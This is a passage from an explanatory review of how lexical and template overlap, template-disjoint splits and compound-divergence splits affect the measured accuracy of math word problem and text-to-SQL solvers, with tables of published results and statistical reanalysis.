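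Neither method reliably removes duplicates, because both minimize an average. Suppose a subset already has 200 problems. One candidate is an exact copy of a chosen problem and overlaps by 4% with each of the other 199, for a total of 1 + 7.96 = 8.96. Another candidate copies nothing but overlaps by 5% with each of the 200, for a total of 10. The greedy program adds the copy because its total is lower. *DisC Diversity* (2012), a paper on selecting varied results, found that maximizing the sum of distances can also select duplicates, whereas maximizing the smallest distance does not. This matters for SingleEq, where many problems, such as those about seashells, differ only in names and numbers. Removing near-copies before the selection would prevent this.

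*DisC Diversity* also found that maximizing the sum tends to select items from the outskirts of a dataset. Among word problems, these would include any with rare vocabulary or misspellings, since a misspelled word matches nothing. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues report misspellings and faulty grammar in some of their web-sourced problems. MAWPS can filter out such problems with a hand-built English grammar that rejects any sentence it cannot parse, and 434 of the 508 problems in SingleEq passed. Applying this filter first would make the program less likely to select problems for their errors.

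### How far overlap fell

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues had the program select half of each dataset, minimizing lexical overlap in one run and template overlap in another:

| Dataset | Lexical overlap, all → half | Reduction | Template overlap, all → half | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 7.9% → 6.1% | 22.8% | 37.2% → 33.0% | 11.3% |
| SingleOp | 7.8% → 6.1% | 21.8% | 25.4% → 24.7% | 2.8% |
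| MultiArith | 9.4% → 7.8% | 17.0% | 22.1% → 19.7% | 10.9% |
| SingleEq | 6.8% → 5.4% | 20.6% | 17.9% → 11.0% | 38.5% |
| SimulEq-S | 6.0% → 4.7% | 21.7% | 12.5% → 2.9% | 76.8% |
| SimulEq-L | 5.7% → 4.4% | 22.8% | 3.3% → 0.1% | 97.0% |

Since a random half would keep about the same averages, these reductions come from the selection.

The lexical reductions are similar everywhere, and small in absolute terms. Two problems of 30 words each, with no word repeated within a problem, have 59 unigrams and bigrams each. At an overlap of 6.8% they share between seven and eight of these, and at 5.4% they share about six. If both problems contain "how many", that phrase alone accounts for three of the shared items ("how", "many" and the bigram). Much of the remaining overlap may be ordinary phrasing that no selection of word problems could avoid.

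The template reductions vary so much because each dataset has a floor, which depends on the number of templates. If a subset of k problems uses m templates equally often, each problem has k/m − 1 partners with the same template among the k − 1 others. The template overlap is therefore

Tmpl = (k/m − 1) / (k − 1)

which is slightly less than 1/m. No subset with m templates can go lower, because an uneven division always creates more matching pairs.

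SingleOp contains only one-operation problems, so it has four templates: a+b, a−b, a×b and a/b. Half of the dataset is 281 problems. The most even division puts 70 problems in each of three templates and 71 in the fourth. Of the 39,340 possible pairs, 9,730 then share a template, or 24.7%, which matches the published figure. The program could hardly improve on the full dataset's 25.4% because the problems were already spread almost evenly across the templates.

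AddSub and MultiArith appear to have reached their floors as well. Three equally common templates would give AddSub 33.0%, and five would give MultiArith 19.7%, which match the table. SingleEq has many more templates, but some are too rare to fill an equal share of 254 problems, so the program runs out of them and has to fill the rest of the subset with common ones.

The published template overlap of 2.9% for SimulEq-S is too low. Kushman and colleagues counted 28 systems of equations in these 514 problems, and with 28 templates, a subset of 257 problems must have an overlap of at least 3.2%. MAWPS must have counted at least 31 templates, probably because it treats equations written in a different order as different templates. A program that selects for new templates will favor such variants, so part of the measured reduction may come from how people wrote the equations down.

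### Why test templates are still familiar

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues evaluated solvers on these subsets with five-fold cross-validation. The selection determines which problems are in the subset, but the folds then divide them without regard to their templates. If a template has c problems in the subset and one of them is in the test fold, each of the others has about a four in five chance of being in the training data. The chance that at least one is there is about

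1 − (1/5)^(c−1)

The chance that a test problem's template also appears in the training set is 0% if the template occurs once, 80% if it occurs twice, 96% if it occurs three times and 99.8% if it occurs five times. In the example with six problems, choosing the subset A, B, C would ensure that no test template appears in the training set. With a second B in the subset, a B problem in the test set would have an 80% chance of sharing its template with a training problem.

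Multiplying template overlap by k − 1 gives the average number of other problems in the subset that share a problem's template. In the selected half of SingleOp, this is about 69, and around 55 of them will be in the training data. A solver tested on an addition problem from this subset has therefore been trained on dozens of other addition problems.

In the selected half of SimulEq-S, the average problem shares its template with about 7 others, of which about 6 will be in the training data. In a random half, it shares its template with 32 others, of which about 26 will be in the training data. In SingleEq, the number in the training data falls from about 36 in a random half to 22 in the selected half. A template matcher can still retrieve the right template in most of these cases, but it has fewer examples for learning which words go with that template. It also gains less from guessing a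 common template when the wording gives little help. A lower score on such a subset could reflect either disadvantage, and it does not measure how the solver would do on templates it has never seen.

SimulEq-L is the exception. An overlap of 0.1% among its 577 problems means about 166 matching pairs, which can involve at most 332 problems. The other 245 or more would each have a template found nowhere else in the subset, so cross-validation would test them with no matching template in training. But no solver at the time could process SimulEq-L, so Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues measured accuracy on SingleEq and SimulEq-S. To make every test template new in those datasets, they would have had to keep all problems with the same template on the same side of the split.

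Near-copies in wording that survive the lexical selection can end up on opposite sides for the same reason.

### What the public code lets a user set

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues published the selection program as part of the MAWPS source code. A user runs it from the command line, giving it a file of questions and the number to select. Two true-or-false settings control whether the program reduces lexical overlap and whether it reduces template overlap. The user can also name an output file.

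Each problem in the input file needs an identifier, its text, a list of equations and a list of answers. In the example that comes with the code, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left, and the equation is X=(70.0-27.0). The program uses the equations to compare templates, so someone would have to add equations to a dataset that has only answers.

The command has no settings for the relative weight of the two overlaps, the starting problem or a maximum overlap for any one pair. It also doesn't support the grammar filter or divide the selected problems into training and test data. A researcher who wants to remove near-copies or apply the grammar filter has to do so before running the command. Because the starting problem is random and ties are common, two runs may select different problems, so a researcher should publish the list of selected problems along with any scores.

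## What low-overlap subsets showed about math word problem solvers

In four papers from 2015 to 2017, researchers tested math word problem solvers on low-overlap subsets. Every solver scored lower when wording repeated less. Lower template overlap had a smaller and less consistent effect. But only one of the four papers included a random subset of the same size, so most of the published drops combine the effects of lower overlap and less training data.

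### The first subsets

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues ran the first experiment in their 2015 paper on ALGES. They picked three subsets of SingleEq with less of both kinds of overlap than the full dataset, and tested ALGES and the template matcher on each with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives overlap as the 2015 ratios, which are the average number of uses per content word and the average number of problems per template.

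| Problems | Lexical overlap | Template overlap | ALGES | Template matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 (all) | 4.3 | 10.4 | 72% | 67% |
| 254 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 66% | 60% |
| 127 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 66% | 46% |
| 63 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 63% | 26% |

The gap between the solvers grew from 5 points to 37. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, even with only 63 problems. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1−p)/n) for an accuracy p on n problems, or about 6 points here. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues concluded that the template matcher depends on overlap and that ALGES is much more robust.

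In this experiment, however, wording and templates both repeated less, and at the same time the training set shrank from about 406 problems to about 50. The paper acknowledges that the two overlaps fell together and leaves separating them to later work. It has no random subsets to show the effect of less training data alone.

On the 254-problem subset, the two solvers had lost almost the same amount, 6 and 7 points. A year later, ALGES scored 67.2% on a random half of SingleEq, so the smaller training set probably explains most of its fall to 66%. Nobody published a score for the template matcher on a random part of SingleEq.

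The template matcher's steep decline came in the two smallest subsets. A template overlap of 2.1 means the 63 problems have 30 templates. With random folds, between 54% and 82% of the test problems would have their template in the training data, depending on how evenly the problems are spread across templates. The template matcher solved only 26%, so it must have failed on many problems whose templates it had stored. It had, on average, fewer than two training problems per template to learn which words go with which equation.

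A random subset of 63 problems would also leave about 50 for training, but the average problem in it would share its template with about 11 others. Testing the template matcher on such a subset would have shown how much of its 41-point drop came from the small training set alone. ALGES still reached 63% with about 50 training problems. It learns about each operation separately, so one addition problem can help it with any equation containing addition.

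### Adding a random half

The MAWPS experiments of 2016 supplied the missing control. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues tested each solver on a full dataset, a random half, a half selected for low lexical overlap and a half selected for low template overlap:

| Data | ALGES on SingleEq | Template matcher on SimulEq-S |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 72.2% | 68.7% |
| Random half | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Low lexical overlap | 63.6% | 61.1% |
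| Low template overlap | 67.0% | 59.9% |

Subtraction separates the effect of size (all problems to random half) from that of overlap (random half to selected half):

| Effect | ALGES | Template matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much data | −5.0 | −1.9 |
| Lower lexical overlap | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Lower template overlap | −0.2 | −6.9 |

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues concluded that dataset size matters less than either kind of overlap. That is true of the template matcher, but halving the data lowered ALGES's performance more than reducing either kind of overlap did.

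The figures for template overlap fit the expectation that the template matcher depends more on repeated templates than ALGES does. But the 2016 experiment ran the two solvers on different datasets. Template overlap fell by 77% in SimulEq-S and by only 39% in SingleEq, so ALGES faced a milder test. The 2015 experiment ran both solvers on the same problems but lacked the random control used in 2016.

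The differences are also small for datasets of this size. An accuracy of about 67% on 254 problems has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between two separate samples of that size has a standard error of 4.2 points. A random half and a selected half share about half their problems, so the standard error of the difference would fall to 3 points if a solver gave the same answers to the shared problems both times. A difference is usually considered reliable when it is at least twice its standard error, which here means 6 to 8.4 points. Only the template matcher's 6.9-point loss from lower template overlap could meet that standard, and only under the assumption that its answers to the shared problems stayed the same.

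Even a reliable difference could have causes other than overlap, such as grammatical errors in the problems. When Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues removed problems that failed their grammar check, ALGES rose from 72.2% to 74.2% and the template matcher from 68.7% to 70.3%, although both had less training data. If the scores rose only because the removed problems were no longer counted, ALGES must have solved about 60% of the 74 problems removed from SingleEq. Selecting problems with unusual wording can pick out more of these ungrammatical ones. If the half with low lexical overlap contained all 74 of them instead of the expected 37, ALGES's score on that half would be about 2 points lower for that reason alone, which is more than half of its 3.6-point loss.

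A similar shift could explain why the template matcher's score fell when template overlap was lower. In its original evaluation on the SimulEq-S problems, it solved 86% of the problems whose template covered more than 20 problems and about 50% of the rest. Selecting for low template overlap replaces problems that have common templates with problems that have rare ones. If the first group's share of the problems fell by 19 percentage points, the score would fall by the full 6.9 points. The solver may do worse on rare templates because it has fewer examples of them or because those problems are harder, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

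### AllArith and its two halves

Roy and Roth used the MAWPS program in their work on unit dependency graphs. From the 831 problems of AllArith they selected two subsets of 415, AllArithLex with low lexical overlap and AllArithTmpl with low template overlap. They also wrote every number in the dataset as a digit. In some earlier datasets, the numbers a solver should ignore appeared as words, which gave them away. All scores come from random five-fold cross-validation:

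| Solver | AllArith | AllArithLex | AllArithTmpl |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITDEP | 81.7% | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| LCA++ | 79.4% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| Template matcher | 73.7% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| ALGES | 60.4% | 51.5% | 51.0% |

The solvers lost between 8 and 16 points on AllArithLex, the subset with less repeated wording. On AllArithTmpl, the subset with less repetition of solution templates, the template matcher lost only 2.4 points, although it is the only solver that cannot produce a new template. ALGES, which can produce new templates, lost 9.4 points.

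Roy and Roth attribute the generally small effect of template overlap to the limited number of templates in arithmetic. Even in AllArithTmpl, the training data contain plenty of examples of the common templates.

In Roy and Roth's 2015 paper, the template matcher scored 73.7% on a set of one-step problems but 2.3% on a set of multi-step problems. In the multi-step set, the folds kept problem types apart, and test templates could be missing from training. Roy and Roth's own solver, the forerunner of LCA++, scored 45.2% on that set. The template matcher's small loss on AllArithTmpl is therefore no evidence that it can handle unfamiliar equations.

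Roy and Roth do not explain why ALGES lost so much on AllArithTmpl. They note that it cannot ignore irrelevant numbers, which lowers its scores on all three datasets. Longer equations may also have contributed to the drop. A subset with evenly spread templates will contain more of the rare ones, which often have several steps. ALGES has to choose among far more possible equations when a problem contains more numbers. The formula in the ALGES paper gives more than 432 equation trees for a problem with one unknown and three numbers, and more than 1.7 million for one with five numbers.

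The comparison between LCA++ and UNITDEP is easier to interpret, because UNITDEP is LCA++ with a map of units added. The map raised accuracy by 2.3 points on AllArith, 5.3 on AllArithLex and 4.8 on AllArithTmpl. If the map identifies 8 as a number of flowers per bouquet, the solver can reject an equation that adds 8 to a number of flowers, even if its training data included no problems about bouquets. But selecting for low overlap also reduced the map's accuracy. UNITDEP predicted the whole map correctly for 73.6% of the problems in AllArith and 67.7% of those in AllArithLex.

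Roy and Roth later corrected several ungrammatical sentences in AllArith and ran the solvers again. The loss from AllArith to AllArithLex shrank from 15.8 to 11.4 points for LCA++ and from 12.8 to 8.3 for UNITDEP. The unit map still added 4.3 points on AllArithLex, but its benefit on AllArithTmpl fell from 4.8 points to 1.5. New random folds may have contributed to these changes. An accuracy of about 67% on 415 problems has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the losses of 2 or 3 points typical for AllArithTmpl could easily be due to chance.

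### Aggregate

The second set of results comes from Roy and Roth's paper on declarative knowledge, which introduced the KNOWLEDGE solver and a larger dataset, Aggregate. Roy and Roth asked crowd workers to edit AllArith problems just enough to change one operation in the solution, for example from addition to subtraction. They added 661 of these perturbed problems to AllArith, bringing the dataset to 1,492 problems, and again used the MAWPS program to select two subsets, this time of 756 problems each. They did not include ALGES.

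| Solver | AllArith | AllArithLex | AllArithTmpl | Aggregate | AggregateLex | AggregateTmpl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template matcher | 72.0% | 64.1% | 70.6% | 54.6% | 45.1% | 54.7% |
| LCA++ | 78.3% | 67.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 53.6% | 63.0% |
| UNITDEP | 79.7% | 71.3% | 77.1% | 69.9% | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| KNOWLEDGE | 77.9% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% | 68.6% |

Every solver did worse on Aggregate than on AllArith, although Aggregate has almost twice as many problems. The template matcher's score fell by 17 points and KNOWLEDGE's by 4.5. Repeated wording raises scores only when the solution repeats too. Many problems in Aggregate have almost the same wording as another problem but a different equation, so a solver that relies on the wording will often pick the wrong operation.

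Patel and colleagues found that the solvers of the time did worse on SVAMP than on the arithmetic part of ASDiv, even though SVAMP's problems are less varied in wording. They concluded that lexical diversity is not a reliable measure of a dataset's quality.

On AggregateLex, KNOWLEDGE beat UNITDEP by a statistically significant 9 points. When lexical overlap was reduced, KNOWLEDGE lost 6.7 points and UNITDEP lost 12.4. Roy and Roth take this to mean that KNOWLEDGE is more robust to low lexical overlap. That may be right, but KNOWLEDGE also starts with 31 hand-written rules and may need fewer examples. Without a random subset of 756 problems for comparison, one cannot tell whether it relies less on repeated wording or copes better with less data. The same limitation applies to the AllArith results, where the selected halves cut the training set from about 665 problems to 332.

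### Using the two halves as controls for each other

The published scores do allow a partial correction. AggregateLex and AggregateTmpl are the same size, so a difference between them cannot come from the amount of data. The same is true of AllArithLex and AllArithTmpl. Subtracting the low-lexical score from the low-template score in the second set of results gives:

| Solver | AllArith halves | Aggregate halves |
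|---|---|---|
| Template matcher | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| LCA++ | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| UNITDEP | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| KNOWLEDGE | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The standard error of a difference between the Aggregate halves is at most about 2.6 points. The differences for the template matcher, LCA++ and UNITDEP are more than three times as large, while the one for KNOWLEDGE could be chance. This is better evidence that the first three solvers relied on repeated wording, and that KNOWLEDGE relied on it less, than the drops from the full datasets are.

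A low-template half is still an imperfect substitute for a random half. The differences understate the effect of wording if rarer templates make the low-template half harder, and overstate it if the low-lexical half contains more misspelled or otherwise odd problems. In the Aggregate dataset, selecting for different wording also tends to separate the perturbed problems from their originals. This leaves fewer pairs from which a solver could learn that "Adam gave Sam 27 marbles" and "Sam gave Adam 27 marbles" require different operations.

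### Neural solvers

By 2018 many researchers were training neural networks to turn the text of a problem directly into an equation. *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems* compares several of them on 2,373 MAWPS problems with 317 templates. Copying the template of the most similarly worded training problem gave the right answer 45.6% of the time. A network that chose among the training templates scored 62.8%. No method restricted to those templates could have exceeded 84.8%, because the other test problems needed templates that did not appear in training. Two networks that wrote equations symbol by symbol could have solved those problems too, but they scored only 25.6% and 44.0% overall. With so little training data, they made too many mistakes on familiar templates for their ability to produce new ones to compensate.

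Later researchers changed the test set and left the training data alone, which removes the effect of training set size. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic-based Data Augmentation for Math Word Problems*, wrote 380 new test problems for Math23K, a collection of about 23,000 Chinese problems. The average similarity between a test problem and the closest training problem was 0.59 for the new test set and 0.69 for the original, where 1 means identical. The share of test problems with a solution template absent from training was 15.5% in the new set, up from 4.0% in the original.

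They tested a basic sequence-to-sequence network, which writes the equation symbol by symbol, and two networks that build it as a tree, GTS and Graph2Tree. They then retrained all three with extra problems generated from the training data:

| Solver | Original test | New test | Original test, extra training | New test, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 66.1% | 30.0% | 71.2% | 53.2% |
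| GTS | 75.6% | 33.2% | 76.1% | 53.2% |
| Graph2Tree | 77.4% | 30.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |

The scores fell by 36 to 47 points. New templates can account for at most about 12 of those points, even if the solvers failed every additional problem that had one. The new test set also has more problems that closely resemble another problem but have a different equation. By one similarity measure, 57% of its problems do, compared with 2% in the original test set. A stricter measure puts the figures at 4% and 2%. In one such pair, a parking lot holds 48 cars and motorcycles. The first problem gives the number of wheels on each motorcycle and asks for the total number of wheels, and the second gives the total and asks for the number on each motorcycle.

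Many of the extra training problems turned a known number into the unknown in this way. Training on the extra problems raised scores on the new test by 20 points or more but hardly changed the tree-building networks' scores on the original one. Much of the initial drop therefore probably came from a kind of question that was rare in training. The experiment does not show how much came from lower overlap in wording.

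Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2020), in *Ape210K*, built a much larger Chinese dataset with 210,488 problems and 56,532 templates. It averages 3.7 problems per template, compared with 10.6 in Math23K by their count. GTS scored 74.3% on Math23K but only 56.6% on Ape210K, even though it had about nine times as many problems to learn from on Ape210K. Another network, StackDecoder, fell from 65.8% to 52.3%, and Zhao and colleagues' own solver fell from 77.5% to 70.2%.

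More varied templates are one possible reason, but Ape210K is also harder in other ways. About 38% of its test problems require a number that the text does not mention, such as the four legs of a rabbit. StackDecoder cannot produce such numbers, apart from 1 and π, so it could solve at most about 62% of the test problems. It solved 52.3%, which is 84% of that maximum and better than its score on Math23K. The missing numbers alone could therefore explain its lower score on Ape210K.

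Zhao and colleagues also report that their solver got 49.1% of the problems whose template occurred once, which make up 44% of the test set. It must have solved about 87% of the others. But templates that occur once in the whole dataset could cover at most 27% of its problems, so they probably counted occurrences in the test set alone, and many of these templates would also occur in training. Problems with rare templates may also be the ones with long equations or with numbers the problem text doesn't mention. The solver scored 47.4% on problems with long equations and 52.9% on those with unmentioned numbers, and Zhao and colleagues did not separate the effects of these features from the effect of template rarity.

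Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the SingleEq, AllArith or Aggregate subsets with language models from 2025 or 2026, although researchers still use the MAWPS datasets. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* counts 15 studies of language models that used them. A rerun would have little room to show a drop in accuracy, because a model that solves every problem in a dataset without first training on part of it will also score 100% on any low-overlap subset. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), the open model Llama 3.1 solved 75% of the MultiArith test problems in a single run and all of them when the answers from 25 runs were combined.

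## Keeping whole templates out of the training set

Selecting a low-overlap subset makes some templates rarer, but random folds still put most templates in both the training and the test data. A template-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all items that share a template together, in either the training or the test data. If six problems use the templates A, A, A, B, B and C, the A and C problems might go into the training data and the B problems into the test data.

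This method keeps the whole dataset, so the training set can be about as large as in a random split. That can avoid a problem with most of the experiments on low-overlap subsets, where a smaller training set could have lowered the score. The score could still drop for reasons other than new templates, such as test solutions with parts the solver has never seen.

### One problem type per fold

Roy and Roth used an early version of this split in a 2015 paper, where they tested their solver on 600 multi-step problems from a worksheet website. There were 100 problems of each of six types: addition then subtraction, subtraction then addition, and the four pairings of addition or subtraction with multiplication or division. Each of the six folds held one type. When tested on problems that needed both addition and multiplication, the solver had trained on each operation but never on the two together.

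The solver's 45.2% accuracy on these problems came partly from recombining what it had learned and partly from two general rules: answers should be positive, and "how many" questions should have whole-number answers. The solver predicted the right operation for 60% of number pairs, but got every pair right in only 25.8% of problems. The rules made up for some of the errors, and without them its accuracy was 29.6%.

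The folds separated problem types, but one template can solve problems of more than one type. For example, (a+b)−c and (a−b)+c both add two numbers and subtract a third, so a template from one fold can solve problems in the other. This may explain some of the 2.3% of problems that the template matcher solved.

### Question splits and query splits

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues applied the idea to eight text-to-SQL datasets. Earlier work had divided question-query pairs at random, which Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call a question split. But many questions have the same query except for values such as names and numbers. In Advising, a dataset about university courses, "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" have the same query apart from the course. If every test query also occurs in training, a system only has to recognize which known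 query fits the question and fill in the values. A query split puts all questions whose queries differ only in these values in the same set.

To find out how far recognition alone could go, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a slot-filling baseline that cannot produce a new query. It collects query templates from the training data. For each question, a neural network labels every word as either irrelevant or the filler of a particular slot, such as the first city. The network also picks one template for the whole question, and the program inserts the labeled words. They compared this baseline with several neural solvers that write a query symbol by symbol, including one that can copy words from the question:

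| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline, question split | Baseline's upper limit | Copying solver, question split | Copying solver, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46% | 69% | 51% | 32% |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57% | 78% | 71% | 20% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52% | 84% | 59% | 5% |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0% | 11% | 81% | 74% |
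| IMDB | 1.5 | 0% | 47% | 26% | 9% |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 1% | 25% | 12% | 4% |

The upper limit is the accuracy the baseline would reach on the question split if it always chose the right template and filled every slot correctly. This is roughly the share of test questions whose query template also occurs in training. On the first five datasets that share is between 69% and 100%, and the baseline scored close to the neural solvers or, on Advising, beat all of them. The baseline scored zero on the query split of every dataset because none of the test templates occur in training.

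The copying solver could write new queries but mostly failed to write the correct ones. Difficulty with names cannot explain this. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced the names in the questions with labels for their type, a similar solver without copying scored 88% on the question split of Advising but 0% on the query split.

Academic is the exception, with a drop of only 7 points. It has almost one query per question, so its question split was already close to a query split. That explains the small drop but not the high score, since IMDB and Yelp also have little repetition and the solver did badly on both splits of each. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also tried query splits with only one question per query on four of the other datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect Academic is easy because its questions are regular. Each begins with "return me", names the information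 wanted, and may then add one or more conditions. A solver can learn each condition separately and combine them in new ways.

The kinds of wrong answers varied by dataset. On the query split of Advising, 675 of the copying solver's 705 outputs matched another query in the dataset except for the names, so the solver was still choosing among known queries even though none of them could be right. On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs matched a known query in this way, while 162 were wrong queries that matched nothing in the dataset. On Scholar, the numbers were 94 and 204 out of 315. Some of the unmatched queries contained only a small error such as an extra comma, and others combined pieces of known queries incorrectly. At least one was correct but failed the exact-match scoring. For the question of which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population, this query looked up the maximum population,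 whereas the reference query sorted the states and took the first.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues do not recommend dropping the question split. If a dataset covers everything its users will want to know, a solver needs to understand the many ways of asking for it, and the question split measures that. The query split measures whether the solver can answer requests for something new. For example, a solver that has learned to list one professor's courses and to list Friday courses should also be able to find that professor's Friday courses.

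The effect of the split also depends on the language of the solutions. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained another solver on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that use logical forms instead of SQL, and the choice of split made little difference. Logical forms are formulas for the meaning of a question, and they follow its wording more closely than SQL does. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues think this closer match helps a solver learn how parts combine. But it also weakens the split, because one version of a request can be in the training set and another in the test set. Their experiment does not show which explanation matters more.

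### New combinations of familiar parts

A template-disjoint split treats all new templates alike, whether they contain a table name that never occurs in training or differ only trivially from a known template. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a split that separately controls the parts (atoms) and their combinations (compounds). If the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", since every part of it is familiar but the combination is new.

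For each atom or compound k, let p(k) be its share of all those in the training data and q(k) its share in the test data. The two divergences are

Atom divergence = 1 − the sum of p(k)^0.5 × q(k)^0.5 over all atoms

Compound divergence = 1 − the sum of p(k)^0.1 × q(k)^0.9 over all compounds

Both divergences are 0 if training and test data have identical shares and 1 if they have nothing in common. The exponents differ because Keysers and colleagues wanted atoms to be about equally frequent on both sides, but cared mainly about whether compounds had appeared in training at all. If one compound makes up 1% of the training data and 99% of the test data, and a second compound makes up the rest of each, the compound divergence is only 0.36. Removing the first compound from training altogether raises it to 0.98. With exponents of 0.5, the same change would raise it from 0.80 to 0.90.

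A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split maximizes compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. A greedy program builds the split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding items to them in turn, each time choosing the item that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes items to undo poor early choices.

The method requires a record of which parts went into each item, so Keysers and colleagues generated their own dataset, CFQ, from 443 rules. It contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, along with queries for a public database. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. Three neural networks trained on about 96,000 questions scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on MCD splits of the same size. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped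 much, because a tenth of the training data gave more than 95% on the random split. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. For example, when asked who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best network ignored "executive produced".

Keysers and colleagues also split CFQ so that no query template, meaning a query with its names and relations masked, appeared in both training and test. The split's compound divergence was only 0.008, compared with 0.000 for a random split and about 0.70 for the MCD splits. CFQ has 34,921 query templates, and a template can be new as a whole even when nearly all the smaller combinations inside it are familiar. The MCD splits also kept most test templates out of training, with only 2% to 8% of them occurring there.

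Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Test queries in MCD splits were also longer on average than training queries, but across all splits the difference in length explained only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence explained 81% to 88%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study found the same decline in networks designed to recombine parts, and pre-training on large amounts of text did not overcome it.

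However, high compound divergence does not always make a split hard. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 in three groups of 20 to 30 datasets. The paper attributes success to the diversity of the training data. The results contradict the broader claim by Keysers and colleagues that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of recombination. Their splits all came from one fixed dataset, and the relation they found may not hold when the training data themselves change.

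People's own questions come without a record of generating rules. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, solved this by looking only at the queries, which have a known grammar. In a query for the longest river, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Their program starts from a random split, swaps items until every atom occurs at least once in training, and then keeps swapping as long as this raises the compound divergence. They applied it to GeoQuery, in a version that uses logical forms, and to Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset that covers many databases. The same databases appeared in training and testing. The solver was T5-Base, a pre-trained language model with 220 million parameters:

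| Dataset | Split | Test items with an unseen atom | Compound divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | random | 1.4% | 0.03 | 91.1% |
| GeoQuery | template-disjoint | 0.9% | 0.07 | 87.0% |
| GeoQuery | maximum divergence | 0% | 0.19 | 54.3% |
| Spider | random | 6.2% | 0.03 | 82.0% |
| Spider | template-disjoint | 30.3% | 0.08 | 59.2% |
| Spider | maximum divergence | 0% | 0.18 | 60.9% |

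On GeoQuery, the template-disjoint split lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which fits the earlier finding that splits by logical form have little effect. On Spider it lowered accuracy by 23 points, about as much as the maximum divergence split, despite having less than half the compound divergence. Unseen atoms account for little of this drop. Nearly a third of the test items contained one, and T5-Base solved 53.9% of those, but it solved only 61.6% of the others, which is still 20 points below the random split.

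The maximum divergence splits have a similar weakness. Shaw and colleagues required only that each atom occur at least once in training, whereas Keysers and colleagues kept atoms about equally frequent in training and test. On GeoQuery, 53% of T5-Base's errors involved an atom that appeared in only one training example, so some of the 37-point drop may come from rare atoms instead of new combinations. A version of T5 about 14 times as large scored higher than T5-Base on the Spider split (69.6%) but slightly lower on the GeoQuery split (51.6%).

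Success on generated data did not carry over to questions written by people either. Shaw and colleagues built a hybrid solver that learns grammar rules from the training data and falls back on T5 when the rules do not apply. It scored 100% on the MCD splits of SCAN, a dataset of generated commands such as "jump twice", while T5-Base scored 15.4%. On the maximum divergence split of GeoQuery, it raised accuracy only from 54.3% to 56.6%. The rules produced an output for less than half of the test questions, although 94% of those outputs were correct.

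### Newer models

Larger models have done better on template-disjoint splits, but nobody appears to have published scores for the frontier models of 2026. Somov and Tutubalina tested several models on a corrected version of Spider. On a template-disjoint split, a method that prompts GPT-4 with relevant examples got 86% right. The larger T5 got 74%, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 67% or 70%, depending on the fine-tuning method. On a split that put short queries in training and long ones in the test, the GPT-4 method fell to 66%, T5 to 28% and Llama 3 to between 30% and 36%.

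Somov and Tutubalina did not run the models on a random split of the same data, so these figures do not show how much new templates lower scores. The low scores on long queries could also reflect their difficulty, since a model has more chances to make a mistake in a long query even if its template is familiar. And a template missing from the fine-tuning data may well have appeared in the pre-training text of GPT-4 and Llama 3.

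Gemma3-1B, a small recent model with one billion parameters, still has trouble with new combinations of operations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning it on tasks that chain operations together. Its accuracy was high when the test chains belonged to the same equivalence classes as the training chains and low when the two sets had no class in common. These results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

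### Choosing what to keep together

Grouping items by template is the natural choice when checking whether a solver reuses solutions. Items in other datasets are related in other ways, and a split by template can put related items in both the training and test sets.

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark of school math problems made from 100 questions in an older collection, GSM8K. It has 250 templates, which are problem texts with blanks for names and numbers. Each original question has two or three templates, at different levels of difficulty. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, needed a pilot set of problems for predicting how much scores vary and a separate set for checking the predictions. Qiu first split the templates at random within each level. No template was in both sets, but nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot set also had a template from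 a different level in the second set.

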